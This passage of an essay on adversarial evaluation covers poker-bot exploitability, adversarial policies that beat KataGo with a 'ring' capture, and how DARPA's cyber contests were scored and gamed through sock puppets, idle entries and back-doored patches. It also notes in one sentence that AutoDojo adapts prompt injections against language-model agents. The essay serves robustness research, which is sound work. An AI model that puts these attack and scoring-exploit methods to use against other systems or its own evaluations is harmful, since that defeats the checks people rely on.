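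The scoring rules often produced different champions. In the 2012 no-limit event, where players could bet any number of their chips, the University of Alberta's Hyperborean never lost a match and won the run-off. Little.Rock won on total bankroll by taking many chips from weaker entries, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, written by a member of the Alberta team.

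The run-off is the better test of strength, but it doesn't measure the worst case. It only tests a program against the other strong programs entered, and most of those were built to be hard to beat rather than to exploit a particular rival.

### What the poker rankings had hidden

Finding the best response to a poker program was long impractical. Two-player limit hold'em has about 9 × 10^17 game states, and visiting each one once would take ten years at three billion a second. Johanson and colleagues cut the computation to just over a day on 72 processors. They saved the most time by using the fact that a player can't see the opponent's cards, so its behaviour is the same whichever of up to 1,326 hands the opponent holds. They could therefore compute that behaviour once for each publicly visible situation and reuse it for every hand.

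They measured seven entries from the 2010 competition with help from the programs' designers. The table gives losses in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. A program that folds every hand loses 750, because it gives up the big blind in half the hands and the small blind, worth half as much, in the others. The placings come from the Computer Poker Research Group (2010), the Alberta team.

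| Program | Top-three placing in 2010 | Loss to Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hyperborean, run-off version** | 3rd, run-off | 3 | 135 |
| **Hyperborean, bankroll version** | 2nd, total bankroll | 1 | 141 |
| **GGValuta** | 2nd, run-off | 7 | 237 |
| **Rockhopper** | 1st, run-off | – | 300 |
| **GS6** | – | 37 | 318 |
| **PULPO** | 1st, total bankroll | 9 | 399 |
| **Littlerock** | – | 77 | 422 |

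Rockhopper won the run-off although it was more than twice as exploitable as the program in third place. Four of its rivals lost fewer than 10 units a hand to it, but those close matches did not show that their worst-case losses ranged from 135 to 399 units a hand. Strong human professionals aim to win about 50 units a hand, so even the safest program had a serious weakness. PULPO's designer had accepted large worst-case losses in order to win more from weak opponents, and the total bankroll rule rewarded that choice.

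The measurements also showed a form of overfitting. Designers couldn't solve the full game, so they solved a simplified version that grouped similar hands. As the calculation ran longer, the strategy kept getting less exploitable in the simplified game, but in the full game its exploitability fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. Teams that could measure exploitability only in the simplified game would have thought they were still improving.

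In 2015 another Alberta program, Cepheus, essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, using more than 900 processor-years of computation. No-limit poker has over 10^160 decision points, too many to calculate a program's exploitability exactly. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) therefore built an attacker whose winnings give a lower bound on the target's exploitability. The attacker uses the target's strategy to work out how likely the target is to hold each possible hand, then makes whichever bet would earn most if neither side bet again.

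Less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand separated the top three programs of 2016, so the organisers played extra matches to separate the leading four. In *ACPC 2016*, Waugh (2016) had to withdraw the results because all those matches had used the same cards. Lisý and Bowling tested the programs that finished second and third, along with some older entries, and each lost more to the attacker than it would have lost by folding every hand.

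A poor attacker can make a weak program look safe. Against a program that calls every bet, with 200 big blinds at stake, the best response is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything if the hand is more likely to win than lose. The attacker gets such a hand half the time and wins three quarters of those bets, for a profit of 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds a hand. Lisý and Bowling's attacker won 49 when it had to wait until the third of the four betting rounds, but only 34 when it could bet from the start, because it bet too early. It won nothing when it could only call or fold.

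### A Go player that amateurs can beat

Go programs can also be beaten by opponents built to exploit them, even though Go has no hidden information and the best programs are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes an attacker trained in games against frozen copies of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network for its move in any position but couldn't see the network's weights. It used those answers to plan ahead, and it learned only from its own moves, which kept it from simply imitating KataGo. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

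The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. This exploit was close to being a quirk of the contest setup. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against the repaired version of KataGo, found a deeper flaw. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps a move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million steps, which would take over an hour a move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of games.

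Training this attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker plays Go so badly that the results form a cycle: it beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat it.

People could learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, a page of the project's website, Pelrine beat the strongest program then available on a popular Go server in 14 of 15 games. Pelrine also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a top professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other players repeated the attack against several other Go programs. The computer attacker did less well against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine understood the idea and could adapt it, whereas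 the attacker still chose its moves as if its opponents would reply like KataGo.

### How far the defences held

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 steps.

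*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. The table shows how often an attacker trained against each defence won when the defender used 65,536 search steps a move.

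| Defence | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| **KataGo's training on ring positions, up to May 2024** | 56% |
| **Nine rounds of attack and defence** | 42% |
| **Vision transformer** | 78% |

All three attackers used variations on the ring. The variations looked much alike to a human, but a defender that had learned to handle one often failed against the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against itself seldom explores positions that neither copy would choose. They also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. A rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life.

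The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. A security contest that uses only a fixed set of reference attacks therefore tests whether defenders can block known attacks, which is easier than finding new ones.

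Tseng and colleagues' paper, revised in January 2025, appears to be the latest published test of Go defences. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the attack on KataGo as a leading example and describes a method that needs less compute, because it searches for situations that an agent handles badly without training an attacker. *AutoDojo* (2026) attacks language-model agents in a similar way to Wang and colleagues' attack, adapting its prompt injections to the defence in use.

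KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). But Shin had a two-stone head start and more time to think, because humans can't compete with the best Go programs on even terms (Go Magic, 2026, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*). Pelrine, by contrast, had beaten a KataGo-based program while giving it nine stones. Shin's match didn't test the ring attack, so it doesn't show how well the 2026 version would resist a newly trained attacker.

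### Someone has to be paid to look

Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before them. Ordinary competition gives people little reason to look for such flaws. Suppose a program in a field of ten could win the full 399 units a hand from PULPO but lost 50 a hand to each of the other eight entries. Its average would be (399 − 8 × 50)/9, or about −0.1. It would finish in the middle of the table even though it had found one of the worst weaknesses in the field.

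A leaderboard of entrants playing one another is therefore little guide to the worst case unless the organisers pay someone to search for it, as later contests did with human attackers. Empirical game analysis can't find the worst case, because it only recombines strategies that somebody has already written. A prize for each successful attack would make it worthwhile to specialise in one target.

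One objection is that real attackers have limits. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that an opponent could win the full 135 units from Hyperborean without knowing its complete strategy in advance. A poker player has to infer that strategy from the hands it sees, and it loses chips while learning. The ring attack needed about 2,200 days (six years) of computation on a single graphics processor, and the researchers could play as many practice games as they wanted. An attacker who can't obtain a copy of the target, or who gets locked out after a few failed attempts, may never find such a flaw.

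This is a good reason not to treat exploitability as a forecast of losses. But an attack can be easy to use even if it was hard to find. Once the ring attack was public, people could use it without any computation, even against programs whose code was secret. If an agent is built on a publicly available model, attackers can practise on that model.

The difficulty of finding a winning attack is also worth measuring. A Go program that always loses to one obscure trick and a program that resigns on its first move are equally exploitable, since each loses every game to its best opponent, but the trick is harder to find. Tseng and colleagues therefore measure both an attacker's win rate and the computation it needs. Organisers of a security contest could do the same by publishing what access attackers had, how many attempts they made and how much they spent. Without those figures, readers can't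 tell whether a defender with no recorded losses is secure or only faced weak attacks, like the poker program that called every bet and lost nothing to an attacker that wasn't allowed to raise.

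## The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2014 to 2016

The researchers who beat KataGo had to organise their own attack because no Go tournament rewarded anyone for finding such a flaw. The Cyber Grand Challenge, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, rewarded programs for finding security flaws in other software, proving that the flaws were real and repairing them, all without human help. More than a hundred teams took part in the 2015 qualifier, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. They competed for nearly $4 million in front of 5,000 people, according to DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016).

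The final was an automated version of capture the flag, an attack-and-defence contest in which every team runs its own copies of the same programs.

### What entrants had to do

The organisers gave all entrants the same challenge sets, which none of them had seen before. Each set was one or more small programs that together provided a network service, such as a text-based game or a web server. Its author had planted at least one flaw in it. Entrants received only the compiled machine code, not the human-readable source code.

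For each set, an entry could submit a replacement meant to keep the service working without the flaw, and an attack that proved the flaw existed. In the qualifier, an attack only had to crash the program. The final required something closer to a real break-in. An attack had to either crash the program in a way that showed the attacker controlled it or read four secret bytes from its memory.

The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA created for the contest. It had only seven system calls, compared with several hundred in Linux. Programs use these calls to request things like memory or input from the operating system. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) explains that DECREE programs were deliberately incompatible with all other software. This kept the experiments isolated and forced entries to work out for themselves how each program behaved.

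All seven finalists searched for flaws with a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs to see which ones crash it. Fuzzing works on fairly large programs but gets stuck when a program requires a particular password or checksum. Symbolic execution can get past such a check by treating the input as an unknown and solving for a value that passes, but it is too slow to use on a whole large program. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) describes how the team's system, Mechanical Phish, combined the two. The team, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, finished third.

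### Multiplying the scores

DARPA scored each challenge set with the formula

score = availability × security × evaluation.

Availability was a score from 0 to 1 that measured whether the replacement still did its job. It was the lower of two marks, one for passing the organisers' functional tests and one for not using much more memory, processor time or file space than the original. In the qualifier, using up to 10% more memory or processor time carried no penalty, and doubling either one reduced availability to 0. In the final, the penalty began above 5%.

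Security measured how well the replacement resisted attack. In the qualifier, it depended on both reference attacks, written by the authors of the challenge sets, and entrant attacks. If R is the share of reference attacks that the replacement blocked, and C is 1 if it blocked every entrant attack and 0 otherwise, then

security = 0 if R = 0, and 1 + (R + C)/2 if R > 0.

Evaluation was 2 if the entry's own attack worked on the original program and 1 if it didn't.

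Suppose a replacement has an availability of 0.9 and blocks three of four reference attacks, but one entrant attack gets through. Its security score is 1 + 0.75/2 = 1.375. If the entry also submitted a working attack, it scores 0.9 × 1.375 × 2 = 2.475 out of a possible 4.

In the final, security was 2 if no rival successfully attacked the service in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 + x/6, where x was how many of the six rivals the entry successfully attacked. DARPA added up these scores over all challenge sets and 96 rounds.

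In *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), the organisers say they multiplied the three parts of the score so that an entry couldn't win by excelling at only one. A program that answers no requests is perfectly secure, but its availability of 0 makes its whole score 0. If the organisers had added the parts, it would have kept its security points.

They also recommend testing a scoring rule on four imaginary entrants, called personas: one that attacks and defends well, one that only defends, one that only attacks and one that does nothing. The next table applies the two formulas to these personas, assuming their attacks and patches work perfectly and ignoring the cost of installing a patch. For the final, it also assumes a single rival that never patches. The organisers' example used a rival that did nothing, and the last column shows what changes if the rival attacks.

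| Persona | Qualifier | Final, passive rival | Final, attacking rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced** | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |
| **Defence only** | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |
| **Offence only** | 1 × 0 × 2 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 |
| **Do nothing** | 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |

An entry that did nothing scored zero in the qualifier, but in the final it scored as much as a perfect defender unless a rival attacked it successfully. If rivals did so in a share q of rounds, it would average 2 − q points per round instead of 2. The final therefore rewarded defence only if the entrants were good at attacking.

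### Planning for sock puppets

The qualifier was online and open to many teams, so the organisers worried that one team might register many others as sock puppets. Such a team could have its puppets submit attacks that all contained a secret marker, then block any input with that marker. If the score had measured the share of entrants' attacks that a team blocked, and 20 of 25 attacks had come from puppets, the team would have appeared to stop 80% of attacks without repairing anything.

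The requirement that every entry block at least one reference attack prevented this, because the organisers' attacks contained no marker. DARPA's draft formula of December 2013 lacked the requirement, and the March 2014 version included it. Under the draft, an entry that returned every program unchanged would have scored at least 1 point per program. An entry that only attacked would have scored 2 points per program, as much as a perfect defender.

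DARPA's FAQ lists four ways of cheating that the organisers had considered. The table shows how the rules dealt with each.

| Scheme | How it would work | Rule against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Stuffing** | A team submits thousands of variants of one attack and gets credit for each | One attack per challenge set |
| **Crash dummies** | Puppets plant secret flaws in their own replacements for their partner to "discover" | An attack earns points only if it works on the original program |
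| **Reference collusion** | Puppets submit attacks that their partner already blocks, to get them into the official set | Entrant attacks never become reference attacks |
| **Consensus collusion** | Puppets submit marked attacks, and their partner blocks the marker | No credit for blocking only some entrant attacks, and none at all without blocking a reference attack |

A sock puppet could still have hurt rivals by finding an attack that worked on their replacements. Each affected rival would have lost its bonus for blocking all entrant attacks, which would have cut a perfect security score from 2 to 1.5. More puppets could not have lowered that score further, whereas each additional helper in the 2004 prisoner's dilemma contest added to the winner's total.

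The safeguards also limited the credit teams could earn for some repairs. In a practice event, some programs had flaws that no reference attack covered, and repairing one could improve only the part of a team's score that depended on entrant attacks. One competitor asked DARPA to add newly discovered attacks to the reference set. DARPA refused, because puppets could then have chosen which flaws counted.

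### Doing nothing would have come third

The organisers dropped reference attacks for the final because they expected entrants to keep replacing their programs, and thought attacks written for the originals would rarely work after the first replacement. Entrants could now download one another's replacements and write a different attack for each rival, which was closer to real hacking than a fixed test was.

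But this made the defenders' scores depend entirely on how well their rivals attacked. All 82 challenge sets in the final had a known flaw, yet entrants proved only 20 of them vulnerable. Defenders lost no points for leaving the flaws in the other 62 unrepaired.

The security researcher fuzyll (2016), in *The Only Winning Move*, used DARPA's published data to calculate how an entry that did nothing would have scored. Such an entry would have earned 200 points per challenge set per round, or 100 if anyone's attack on that set had succeeded in that round (published scores are the formula's result multiplied by 100).

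| Entry | Team | Points |
|---|---|---|
| **Mayhem** | ForAllSecure | 270,042 |
| **Xandra** | TECHx | 262,036 |
| **An entry that did nothing** | – | 258,500 |
| **Mechanical Phish** | Shellphish | 254,452 |
| **Rubeus** | DeepRed | 251,759 |
| **Galactica** | CodeJitsu | 247,534 |
| **Jima** | CSDS | 246,437 |
| **Crspy** | Disekt | 236,248 |

Third place was worth $750,000. The replay may slightly overstate the idle entry's score. Some attacks may have failed only because every finalist had already patched the flaw, and these would have worked on an entry that never patched. Team Shellphish made a stricter estimate, assuming that once an attack had succeeded against anyone, it would have succeeded against the idle entry in every later round. This gave the idle entry 255,678 points, still enough for third.

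Mayhem developed a fault and captured nothing after round 49. From round 50 to the end, it scored within 300 points of what fuzyll calculated for an entry that did nothing. It won on the lead it had built up before round 50.

fuzyll still thought the design was sound. DARPA wanted systems that understood a flaw well enough to both prove and repair it, and without reference attacks only such systems would consistently gain points. On this view, the result showed how hard the problem was. That is partly right, since better attackers would have made idleness expensive. But the organisers knew that this was the first contest of its kind and could have allowed for weak attackers.

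The organizers could have fired reference attacks only at programs that an entrant had not yet replaced. An idle entry would then have scored 100 points for each set in each round, or 142,200 in total, and would have finished far behind everyone else. However, almost any change to a program can break an attack written for the original, so entrants might have made cosmetic changes instead of repairs. Only rivals' attacks could then have exposed those changes as cosmetic.

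### When a patch was worth its cost

Installing a replacement program in the final took the service offline for one round, and the team scored nothing for that service during the round. The organisers wanted to imitate the losses caused by downtime and give rivals a chance to inspect the new program. On the formula's original scale, a working service earned 2 points in a round without a successful attack and 1 point in a round with one. A patch therefore lost the team 2 points and saved 1 point for each round in which it prevented a successful attack, so it had to do this in more than two rounds to raise the team's score.

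If the team's own attacks were also earning points, the points lost in the offline round and the points saved by the patch would rise in proportion, so the threshold would stay the same. If rivals were already attacking the service successfully, the team would lose only 1 point in the offline round, and the patch would recover it by preventing successful attacks in one more round.

A team that patched before any attack also had to consider that an attack might never come. If p is the probability that rivals can break into a service and n is the number of attacked rounds the patch would then prevent, patching in advance pays when

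p × n > 2.

In the final, p was 20/82, or about 0.24, so n had to be more than about 8 rounds for patching in advance to be worthwhile. DARPA promised to plan at least ten rounds for each challenge set, but a patch could not go live until the fourth round. In a set that ran for only ten rounds, a patch could protect at most seven, so patching in advance would have lost points on average.

Team Shellphish had expected rivals to break into about 70% of the sets, because entrants had crashed about that share in the qualifier. The team patched nearly every set, which looks sensible at that rate because a patch has to prevent only three attacked rounds to be worthwhile.

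Most sets ran for more than ten rounds. Fuzyll's figures imply 1,422 set-rounds (one challenge set in one round), or about 17 rounds per set. An attack succeeded against at least one finalist in 259 of these set-rounds, or about 13 for each of the 20 vulnerable sets. These totals allow a rough comparison of three policies for an entry that never attacks.

| Policy | Calculation | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
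| **Never patch** | 259 attacked rounds × 100 | 25,900 |
| **Patch all 82 sets in advance** | 82 offline rounds × 200 | 16,400 |
| **Patch the 20 vulnerable sets after the first attack** | 20 × (2 attacked rounds × 100 + 1 offline round × 200) | 8,000 |

By this calculation, patching everything would have beaten patching nothing, and patching only after an attack would have beaten both. But the table assumes that every patch works perfectly the first time and slows nothing down, and it leaves out attacks that arrive before an advance patch can go live. It also assumes that a team notices a break-in by the next round. That was hard in practice because a crash could have many causes and the recorded network traffic was difficult to interpret.

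Shellphish produced 78 patches, then had to withdraw ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. A bug also made the system submit some patches more than once. Altogether, the team lost about 17,000 points to offline rounds. Rivals still broke into its services in 68 set-rounds, which lost it roughly 6,800 points, compared with 25,900 for an entry that never patched. The patches therefore saved about 19,000 points, only slightly more than the team lost to downtime, and the broken and slow replacements seem to have made patching a net loss.

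When the team recalculated its score without any patches, it rose from 254,452 to 267,065, enough for second place. Patching each program only after attacking it would have scored 271,506 and won. That strategy treated the team's own successful attack as a warning that rivals might find the same flaw. Both recalculations assume that rivals would have behaved the same way. Other finalists might also have scored higher under different circumstances, such as Mayhem if it hadn't broken down.

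Other entrants also used patches poorly. One replaced all but three of its services, whether or not anybody had attacked them. Another sensibly patched only after a break-in, but then left broken replacements running because its designers had at the last minute removed the code that responded to poor availability.

The 8-round threshold applies only to this group of entrants. If they had broken into 60 of the 82 sets, a patch would have needed to prevent attacks in only about three rounds. Designers had to guess how strong their rivals' attacks would be, and a program tuned to the 2016 final would have patched too little against better attackers.

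### Tactics nobody had asked for

The rules set no penalty for a failed attack, and each entrant could attack every service of every rival ten times per round. Some entrants therefore attacked constantly, even when they had no attack that worked. One guessed the secret bytes at random and was right once, but at least twice it replaced a working attack with a random guess. Price and colleagues point out that harmless attacks could still waste a rival's time and hide the real ones.

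Another team designed attacks that kept the victim's processor busy even after the attacks had scored. All of a team's services shared one machine, so this could slow the victim's other services too. The organisers had limited the number of attacks to stop entrants from flooding one another with traffic, but they hadn't considered that a single attack could have a similar effect. They did not work out whether these attacks changed anyone's score.

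Entrants could study their rivals' replacements, and some prepared for this. One team added a decoy flaw that looked easy to exploit in common analysis tools, but the program could never reach it on the contest's hardware. Several rivals wasted attacks on it. Other teams hid back doors in their replacements so that any rival who copied one would be open to attack, but no rival did.

DARPA had published the replacements partly so that entrants could find new flaws introduced by bad patches. Price and colleagues found no case of this. Shellphish had avoided analysing rivals' programs in depth, because rivals could easily write code that crashed or slowed the analysis tools. Publishing the replacements therefore did little to test the quality of the patches, and it meant that rivals could copy them, which the back doors were meant to deter.

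The clearest quirk of the arena came from an attempt to make the performance score fairer. Many programs were so small that even a modest repair could look like a large increase in memory or processor time, so the organisers padded them with an unneeded PDF document and a calculation that processed it. Entrants could remove the padding and use the freed memory and processor time for general-purpose defences that would otherwise have lost them points. The padding therefore partly defeated the purpose of the performance penalty, which was to encourage repairs to the specific flaw.

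Some of these tactics are more useful as evidence than others. Real defenders face decoys, back doors and attacks that exhaust a machine, so an arena that allowed them could teach something about them, while stripping out an unnecessary PDF taught entrants only about this contest.

### The organisers' own lessons

Price and colleagues advise organisers to try to exploit a scoring rule themselves before entrants do, using personas like the four above. Doing this led them to the reference-attack requirement in the qualifier and the offline round in the final. But the results depend on the opponents assumed for each persona. The calculation for the final gave an idle entry 2 points out of 4 against a passive rival. How serious that was depended on how many attacks would succeed, so the organisers could have tried several rates of successful attack. At the rate that occurred, an idle entry averages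 1.82 points per set-round, or 45% of the maximum, while Mayhem earned 47%.

They also recommend making every measurement reproducible, so that replaying a round with the same inputs gives the same scores. All the random numbers in the final came from a single starting value. To show that nobody had chosen this value to favour an entrant, DARPA calculated it from phrases supplied by the finalists and a phrase of its own, which it had committed to beforehand by publishing a code. It used a similar method in the qualifier to prove that it had selected the unscored diagnostic programs in advance.

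Performance was harder to reproduce. In the first round of each challenge set, all seven teams ran identical programs, so they should have had identical availability. Team Shellphish found that average availability ranged from 0.9985 for the luckiest team to 0.9824 for Shellphish, the unluckiest. They calculated that swapping the two teams' luck would have shifted their relative scores by 3.2%, more than the 2.9% between second and third place. Luck could therefore have changed several of the lower places, but not Mayhem's win.

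One service could also affect the measured performance of another. After Shellphish patched one service in round 39, the measured performance of all the services it had already patched collapsed. The team's score fell from 2,792 in that round to 1,048 in the next, and its system withdrew every patch it had installed. Two other teams told Shellphish that they had had similar problems.

Price and colleagues particularly regret using wall time, or elapsed clock time, to measure the slowdown from filtering network traffic. Short programs finish so quickly that small delays elsewhere in the system look like large slowdowns. The organisers had to move all their infrastructure to a different operating system to get repeatable results. Most entrants still avoided network filters because they couldn't predict the penalty, so the contest produced little evidence about a defence it had been designed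 to include.

The organisers also concluded that they should have explained more clearly what they were measuring. To discourage gaming, they had kept some details of the performance score secret and let teams learn about it through practice matches, which typically lasted about five rounds and began without warning. Some teams misunderstood the score as a result, and entrants still discovered the padding.

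### What carried over

The final showed that machines could do all three jobs unaided. Mike Walker, who ran the programme, said in Nextgov's *Highlights from DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) that machines had patched many flaws within minutes without damaging the software. One entrant also found a flaw that the organisers hadn't intended. DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem would be the first machine to compete in the human capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference held the same week.

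About a year later, Mayhem's makers won a two-year, seven-figure contract to apply the technology to military systems, including Navy ships and aircraft, according to CyberScoop. In 2020 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the US military, followed this with a five-year contract worth $45 million, more than 20 times Mayhem's $2 million prize. C4ISRNET's *DIU awards $45M contract for weapon systems cybersecurity* (2020) reports that units of the Air Force, Navy and Army had already been working with the company. A repeat order from a customer that has used a product is better evidence of its value than a first contract, which a famous victory might have helped to win.

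There is less public evidence of what Mayhem found. Inside Defense reports the Defense Innovation Unit's claim that tools from the project detected unknown flaws in aircraft software within minutes, but the unit was describing its own programme. The technology also built on earlier research. ForAllSecure grew out of university work and dates from 2012, before the contest began. Bugcrowd, a security testing firm, bought the company, by then called Mayhem Security, in November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd acquires AI security startup Mayhem* (2025). It was still small, with a staff of 11 according to CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing*.

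Researchers used what DARPA and the entrants released. *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) describes the challenge programs and DECREE as a common platform for comparing systems. The programs suit this because each comes with a known flaw, an attack that proves it and tests that show whether a repair has broken anything. Shellphish released all of Mechanical Phish as open source, and *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017) built on it to combine automated analysis with human help. fuzyll used the public score data to work out how well an idle entry would have done.

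DECREE limited how far these results applied to other operating systems. Shellphish thought DECREE's simplicity was the main reason the contest was possible with the technology of the time. But the team called Mechanical Phish a "glorified research prototype" and said it could handle Linux programs only if they used a very limited number of system calls. Making it useful elsewhere would require modeling another operating system's behavior, which DECREE had allowed entrants to skip.

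The programs were more varied than this suggests. *Rise of the HaCRS* notes that DECREE set no limit on a program's complexity and that the challenges included design software and web servers. Price and colleagues nevertheless describe them as simple services, much smaller than most real ones. *ATLANTIS* (2025), by a finalist team in DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, calls the 2016 contest a proof of concept on a "contrived computer architecture". That team had some reason to stress the difference between the contests, but DARPA seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since the later contest replaced DECREE with real open-source software (*SoK*, 2026).

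## The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

In 2023 DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge, its second contest for systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. It used real open-source software, such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, instead of small programs written for the contest, and gave entrants the source code in C or Java. Entrants could also use large language models, which hadn't been available in 2016.

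Each team worked on its own copies of the same software in an isolated network, and teams no longer attacked one another's systems. To prove a flaw, an entry had to supply an input that crashed the software through a harness, a small test program that feeds data to one part of the software. The entry didn't have to show that an attacker could take control.

Forty-two teams competed for places in the final. In the semifinal, DARPA (2024) tested nearly 40 systems on five projects, and seven teams advanced to the final. Team Atlanta won the 2025 final and $4 million. Trail of Bits won $3 million for second place, and Theori won $1.5 million for third.

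### Counting the flaws

The final ran for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for model use. *SoK*, the main study of the final, reports 53 projects. Five had no harness and didn't count towards the score, which left 48 projects with 63 planted flaws. The study's authors include members of Team Atlanta and of Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped run the contest, so they had unusually good access but were not neutral.

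DARPA's published figures are inconsistent. Its slides for the award ceremony, *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, listed 70 planted flaws, of which the teams together found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%). DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raised the shares to 86% and 68%. The corrected announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), refers to the flaws as "63 challenges". It also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but it is a share of all 63, and the teams patched 80% of those they identified.

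In the semifinal, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Results improved in the final, but the improvement is hard to interpret because the flaws were different, the weaker teams had been eliminated and the rules for patches had changed.

### Points for speed and for linking findings

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) set the following values. Some projects came with a warning like those from code-checking tools, and entrants had to judge whether it was correct.

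| Submission | Points at the start | Points at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Input that proves a flaw** | 2 | 1 |
| **Working patch** | 6 | 3 |
| **Correct verdict on a warning** | 1 | 0.5 |

The value fell steadily over the time allowed, which was 12 hours for a search of a whole project and 6 hours for a search of a recent change to one. DARPA multiplied the starting value by

τ = 0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time).

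In a 12-hour task, a proof submitted after 3 hours earned 2 × (0.5 + 9/24) = 1.75 points, and a patch submitted after 6 hours earned 6 × (0.5 + 6/24) = 4.5. Spending an extra hour checking a patch lowered its score by only 0.25 points, so the team Shellphish waited at least an hour before submitting patches and tested each one with five minutes of fuzzing. All 11 of its counted patches were correct.

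Teams could score more points by submitting a bundle, a claim that a proof and a patch concerned the same flaw. A bundle added half the combined value of its parts if it was correct and subtracted the same amount if it was not. In the example, a correct bundle would raise the total from 6.25 points to 9.375. If the patch repaired a different flaw, the total would fall to 3.125. Leaving aside the separate accuracy penalty, bundling raised a team's expected score only if the team was more than 50% sure of the link.

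Linking a warning correctly could add up to 3 points, so the best possible bundle was worth 7. Under DARPA's rules, an incorrect bundle lost the warning points, so the lowest possible score was −4, although *SoK* gives it as −7. The finalists submitted 99 bundles and got 91 right. Seven of the eight failures came from patches that didn't work, and one came from a wrong pairing.

### How Theori lost second place

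DARPA multiplied a team's score for each project by

1 − (1 − r)^4,

where r was the share of its submissions for that project that were accurate. *SoK* reports penalties of about 6% at 50% accuracy and 13% at 40%. The formula gives multipliers of 0.9375 and 0.8704, the same values as in the study's appendix. At 90% accuracy the penalty is only 0.01%, while at 20% it is 41%.

Redundant patches and patches that didn't stop the crash counted as inaccurate. Extra proofs of the same flaw didn't count either way. Patches that failed the functional tests didn't either, because developers normally revise a patch after such a failure.

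Theori would have scored 227.0 points without penalties. It lost 16.3 points to them and finished with 210.7, behind Trail of Bits, which scored 219.4 and won $1.5 million more in prize money. Only 20 of Theori's 63 counted patches were accurate. Many of the inaccurate ones came in bursts on one or two projects, probably because its system generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates. Trail of Bits (2025) also credited its second place to accuracy, before DARPA had released the detailed results.

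The formula penalized floods of bad submissions much more effectively than it discouraged guesses. Suppose a team has earned 12 points on a project with three accurate submissions and has also made three inaccurate ones, so its score is 12 × 0.9375 = 11.25. If it submits another patch worth 4.5 points, its score rises to 16.5 × (1 − (3/7)^4) = 15.94 if the patch works and falls to 12 × (1 − (4/7)^4) = 10.72 if it fails. The team gains 4.69 or loses 0.53, so it should expect to benefit from submitting any patch with more than about a 10% chance of working. A maintainer would probably stop reading patches if only one in ten were good.

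### Repairs after the semifinal

In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had itself proved, which penalised systems good at repair but poor at discovery. In the final, a team could score with a patch alone. The organisers tested each patch against all seven teams' proofs of the flaw, plus their own, and the patch had to stop every crash. Trail of Bits welcomed this in *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) because it rewarded patches that removed the cause of a flaw instead of blocking one particular input.

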